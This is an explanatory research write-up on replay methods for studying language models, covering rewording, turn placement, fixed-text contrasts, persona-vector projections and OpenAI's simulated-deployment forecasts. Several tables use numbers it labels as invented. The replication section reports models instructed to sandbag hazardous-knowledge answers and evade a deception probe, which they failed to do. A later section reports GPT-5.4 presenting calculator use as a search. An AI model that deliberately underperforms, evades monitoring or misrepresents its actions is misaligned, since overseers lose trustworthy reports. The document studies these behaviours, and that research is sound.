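An experiment can partly separate what was said from who wrote it by having another model reword a reply without changing its claims. Moving the same reply out of the assistant's turn then shows how much the result depends on the model reading the reply as its own. No published replay of a long conversation appears to combine both changes, so the example below uses invented results.

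### Nine versions of one conversation

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a long conversation about chakras inverts a factuality probe. She starts with a live conversation in which the tested model wrote every reply. She then has a second model reword those replies without changing their claims, and separately answer the same user messages in its own way. The same model has to do both, because otherwise the reworded replies and the new answers would differ in style as well as in claims.

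She presents each set of replies in three versions. In the first, the replies are in the assistant's turns, as in an ordinary replay. In the second, the user pastes the whole conversation into a message as a transcript. In the third, the assistant tells a story in which two characters have the conversation word for word. After each version, she asks the same questions about chakras, supplies both answers, and computes the margin, which was +5 before any conversation.

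| Source of the replies (invented margins) | Assistant's turns | User's message | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | −6 | 0 | +3 |
| Tested model, reworded by the second model | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| Second model | +1 | +2 | +4 |

To find the effect of wording in the assistant's turns, she subtracts the margin for the tested model's replies (−6) from the margin for the reworded ones (−4), which gives 2. To find the effect of the claims, she subtracts the margin for the reworded replies (−4) from the margin when the second model makes its own claims (+1), which gives 5. So in this example the claims matter more than the wording. Placement matters too. Moving the tested model's replies from its own turns into the user's message raises the margin by 6, and moving them into a story raises it by 9.

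An interaction is present when one effect depends on another. Rewording changes the margin by 2 in the assistant's turns but by 0 in the user's message, so the interaction between wording and placement is

[−4 − (−6)] − [0 − 0] = 2

The model would then be sensitive to its own wording only where that wording normally appears. The effect of wording averages about 0.7 across the three placements, but that average does not describe the effect in any one of them, so researchers should publish every cell of the table.

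The design lacks a condition with the second model's claims in the tested model's words, which would show whether wording matters equally for both sets of claims. The transcript and the story also combine many turns into one, which could itself change the margin. One conversation gives only one number per cell, so it can't show how much the numbers vary between conversations. The researcher would need to repeat the whole table with many conversations and take the differences within each one before averaging.

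### Parts of the design that researchers have tried

Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models read one another's answers, and they also varied where the answers appeared. Llama-3.1-70B read them in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or without a chat template. Its output entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap between its own answers and the other models' was largest in the assistant's turn. This is the same kind of interaction as in the invented table.

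After supervised fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text when the text appeared in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy in the other two formats. Averaging across the three formats might therefore have misleadingly shown little or no effect of authorship. However, the five models wrote different answers, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of an answer's claims from the effect of its wording.

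Wang and colleagues did separate these, for their questions about trivial preferences. The inserted text argued for or against the model's preference, in the model's own wording or another model's. They fitted a regression to the results:

log odds = β₀ + β₁ · direction + β₂ · wording + β₃ · (direction × wording) + placement + *u*ᵢ

Here "direction" is 1 if the text opposed the model's preference and 0 otherwise, and "wording" is 1 if another model had reworded it. The term *u*ᵢ allows for differences between questions, and β₃ is the interaction between direction and wording. For detection by Claude Opus 4.5, β₃ was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.05. Rewording by another model therefore made Opus more likely to flag a text by about the same factor whether or not the text opposed its preference. The interaction for resistance was also not distinguishable from zero.

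"About the same factor" refers to odds and may not hold for percentages. If rewording multiplies the odds of detection by 4, a rate of 5% rises to about 17%, and a rate of 30% rises to about 63%. A table of percentages would show an interaction, with gains of 12 and 33 points, while the regression shows none. Both are correct, so a study has to state which scale it uses.

The regression also gives each placement its own starting level but assumes that wording has the same effect in every placement. That assumption may be too simple for some models. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash's resistance fell by 21 percentage points when another model reworded an inserted opening.

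### Why new replies change too much

Comparing a replay with a live conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues did, doesn't separate what was said from who wrote it, because a model that writes new replies will also make different claims. Asked what a blocked throat chakra does, one model might describe what practitioners believe, and another might say that it can sense the blockage. If the probe then gives different readings, the researcher can't tell whether the author or the claim caused the difference.

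The user's side of the conversation also changes, since each message responds to what the model has just said. Wang and colleagues had this problem when an automated auditor played the user. The auditor adapted its messages to each model's earlier replies, so any difference between transcripts came from the model and auditor together. Keeping the user's messages fixed avoids this, but they may stop making sense as replies to the model.

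Rewording changes the claims less, but it can still alter them. For example, "I can feel your throat chakra" might become "I sense some tension around your throat chakra", which is weaker and vaguer. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 predict the final choice from each inserted text alone, and they discarded texts where it predicted the wrong option. This check catches texts that reverse an opinion, but it could miss texts that only weaken it.

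Rewording also changes a reply in ways that don't depend on who does it. A reworded reply tends to follow the original's order and may lack the connections to earlier turns that a fresh reply would have. The researcher can measure this effect by adding a version in which the tested model rewords its own replies. If this self-rewording changes the margin as much as the second model's rewording did, the change comes from rewriting and not from the second model's style.

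Another option is to generate many rewordings and keep those with the same average surprise as the original. This removes the most obvious difference between familiar and unfamiliar text, but passages with the same average can still differ in how surprise is spread across their tokens. Ten tokens with a surprise of 0.3 nats each have the same average as nine tokens at 0.05 and one at 2.55. Text that matches the original in the assistant's turn may also stop matching in the user's message, because the model's predictions depend on whose turn it is.

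Matching texts on surprise can remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. If another author's wording changes the model's activations because it is surprising, selecting unsurprising rewordings will make authorship look unimportant. Matching tests whether authorship has an effect beyond surprise. To measure the total effect, the researcher should leave surprise unmatched and report it.

### The same reply after a different instruction

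All these comparisons change the words of the reply. A fixed-text contrast keeps every word and changes only an earlier instruction. If *c* and *c*′ are the two instructions and *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ are the tokens of the reply so far, the difference at position *t* is

*F*(weights, *c*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ) − *F*(weights, *c*′, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ)

When the same reply follows two different instructions, its words alone can't explain a difference in the model's internal state. The difference must come from the instructions, including any effect they have on how the model processes the reply. Some deception probes are trained this way, on the same true sentence after "honest" and "deceptive" prompts.

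However, the same reply may not be equally on-policy under both instructions. A model that would probably have written it after one instruction may be very unlikely to write it after the other, so the two versions can differ in surprise as well as in the property being studied. Researchers should therefore compute the reply's surprise under both instructions. It also helps to give the instructions the same number of tokens, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did with their paired requests, so that the reply starts at the same position.

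### Thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 to write a particular sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. In another version, he told it not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the activations on the sentence matched a vector for the word. The match was stronger when he told Claude to think about the word, but it was above his baseline even when he told it not to. He found this in every Claude model he tested.

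An independent replication in 2026 used 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. The researchers supplied the sentence as the assistant's reply, so its tokens were the same under both instructions. They used 50 words and 50 sentences, and compared each word's vector with vectors for unrelated words, such as "umbrella", to see how much similarity would occur by chance.

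All 14 models represented the word more strongly than this baseline when the prompt told them to think about it. When the prompt told them not to, the representation was near the baseline, though often slightly above it. The gap between the two conditions generally appeared in the second half of the layers. It showed no clear trend with model size in the Qwen or Gemma families, though each family had too few models to rule one out.

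The researchers also tried prompts that mentioned the word without asking the model to think about it, such as "There is no such thing as" followed by the word. The gap between the positive and negative versions of these prompts was much smaller, so a nearby negation explains little of the main result.

Differences in surprise probably don't explain it either. The Qwen and Gemma models gave a high probability to copying the sentence correctly under both instructions. The last token was an exception, because the models often expected the sentence to continue when told to think about the word. The researchers therefore left that token out of their main copying measure.

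A mechanism Lindsey had suggested could explain these results more simply than the idea that models control their own thoughts. The instruction would lead the model to mark some tokens as worth attending to. The mark would be part of those tokens' keys, so later attention heads would draw on those tokens more or less heavily. The researchers who ran the replication favour this explanation because they think a model with 270 million parameters is unlikely to monitor and regulate its own state. But they did not trace the attention heads involved.

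In a fixed-text contrast, the tokens of the reply are the same, so the instruction can affect how the model processes the reply only through attention. Finding that attention carries the effect would therefore not confirm the simpler explanation. Researchers would also have to show that the "think" instruction changes the keys in the proposed way, and that changing only those keys removes the difference.

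The replication also tested whether models could use this ability when they wrote their own replies. The researchers told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to answer questions about hazardous knowledge incorrectly and to hide that they were doing so. They added further instructions, such as to suppress any "deception features" that a probe might detect. Both models kept giving wrong answers, and the added instructions did not lower the deception probe's performance beyond noise at any layer. So despite the clear effect on a supplied sentence, these models did not evade the probe in a live task. The live task also differed in that it involved deception rather than a single concrete word.

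### Subtracting the model's own answers

When replies do differ in both author and claims, a researcher can at least measure how far they are from what the model would have said. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure for this, the projection difference, in *Persona Vectors*. For each prompt *x*ᵢ there is a supplied response *y*ᵢ and a response *y*′ᵢ that the model generates itself. If *a* is the average activation over a response and *v* is a direction of length 1, the projection difference over *N* prompts is

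Δ*P* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*′ᵢ) ] · *v*

Suppose *v* is a direction for sycophancy. A high score on the supplied responses alone could mean that the responses are sycophantic, or that the prompts tend to elicit flattery from anyone. Subtracting the score of the model's own responses to the same prompts controls for the prompts' effect. A positive Δ*P* means that the supplied responses lie further along *v* than the model's own.

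Chen and colleagues used the measure to predict, before fine-tuning, how far a set of training responses would shift a model towards a trait. This prediction doesn't require separating claims from wording, because fine-tuning trains the model on both.

Replayed responses from two models can differ in both wording and claims, but having one model reword the other's responses can separate the two effects. With invented numbers, suppose the average projection is 1.5 for the tested model's responses, 1.9 for the same responses reworded by a second model, and 3.1 for the second model's own. The total difference is 3.1 − 1.5 = 1.6, of which 0.4 comes with the change of wording and 1.2 with the change of claims. This split depends on how well the rewording changes the style while keeping the claims, and it assumes that the direction measures the same trait in text by another author.

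### Real conversations with a new last reply

Researchers can also keep a conversation's history and let the tested model write what comes next. OpenAI called this approach "production evaluations" in a December 2025 post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll, and has since used it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off just before one of the old model's replies, and has the new model write that reply. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an overview.

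The new model writes the last reply, so that reply is on-policy for the conversation it appears in. But an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the user's later messages respond to them, so the new model might never have brought the conversation to that point. This problem doesn't arise when the new model answers the user's first message, because there are no earlier replies. When the model uses tools, its reply can also depend on websites or files that may have changed since the original conversation. In tests on coding agents, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

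Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much the old histories mattered. They compared three rates for each kind of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4:

- its rate in real use after release
- its rate when it rewrote last replies in GPT-5.4's own conversations
- its rate when it rewrote last replies in GPT-5.2's conversations

The gap between the first two rates measures errors in the simulation, since GPT-5.4 wrote the earlier replies in both. The gap between the last two measures the effect of the older histories, with the simulation held constant. Each gap is expressed as a ratio, with the larger rate on top. With invented rates of 20, 10 and 18 per 100,000 replies, the simulation would lower the rate by a factor of 2 and the older histories would raise it by a factor of 1.8. These errors would nearly cancel, so the final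 forecast of 18 would look almost perfect.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for using off-policy histories, at least between closely related models. Williams and colleagues warn that it doesn't show the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do.

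The comparison doesn't isolate authorship, either. GPT-5.2's conversations took place at a different time, and its users may have asked for different things, so the factor of 2.5 combines changes in the users with changes in the replies. A test with WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from 2023 and 2024, has the same problem. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, but WildChat differed in its users and topics as well as its models.

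The forecasts were useful mainly where behaviour changed. Across all 20 categories, they did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than that assumption in 8. Williams and colleagues improved the simulation and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at the model's results in real use.

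OpenAI adds that models don't seem able to tell simulated conversations from real ones. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all conventional tests. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 had written both the earlier replies and the new last reply in each simulated conversation, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice a history written by its predecessor.

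### What a study should report

A replay study should identify the source of every turn, including the user's. For a model's replies, this means the exact model, the system prompt, the temperature and any later edits. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the base version of Llama's entropy stayed roughly constant as it generated text at a temperature of 1 but fell at lower temperatures. Two sets of text can therefore differ because of temperature, even if the same model wrote both.

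Researchers should publish the chat template, ideally with the full token sequence, because formatting and hidden tags can reveal to the model that a reply came from elsewhere. They should also state whether the original replies came after hidden reasoning that the replay leaves out.

Experiments should report surprise and output entropy for every source and placement, as distributions over tokens as well as averages. If a probe's reading changes most where the text is most surprising, unfamiliar wording is a plausible cause. Studies that test whether a model detects inserted text should report detection separately from resistance, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

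Every replay experiment needs an on-policy arm with enough live conversations to show how much the reading varies between them. Researchers should also run some of those conversations back through the replay software. The words and their author are unchanged, so any difference in the reading beyond rounding points to the software, the template or missing text. Having GPT-5.4 answer its own conversations is the same check.

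Researchers who claim that a direction affects behaviour should test this causally on both live and replayed conversations. They can steer along the direction, or replace the activations from one version of the conversation with those from another, and then let the model write the next reply. If the intervention changes the model's behaviour only after the scripted history, the effect may depend on something the script introduced.
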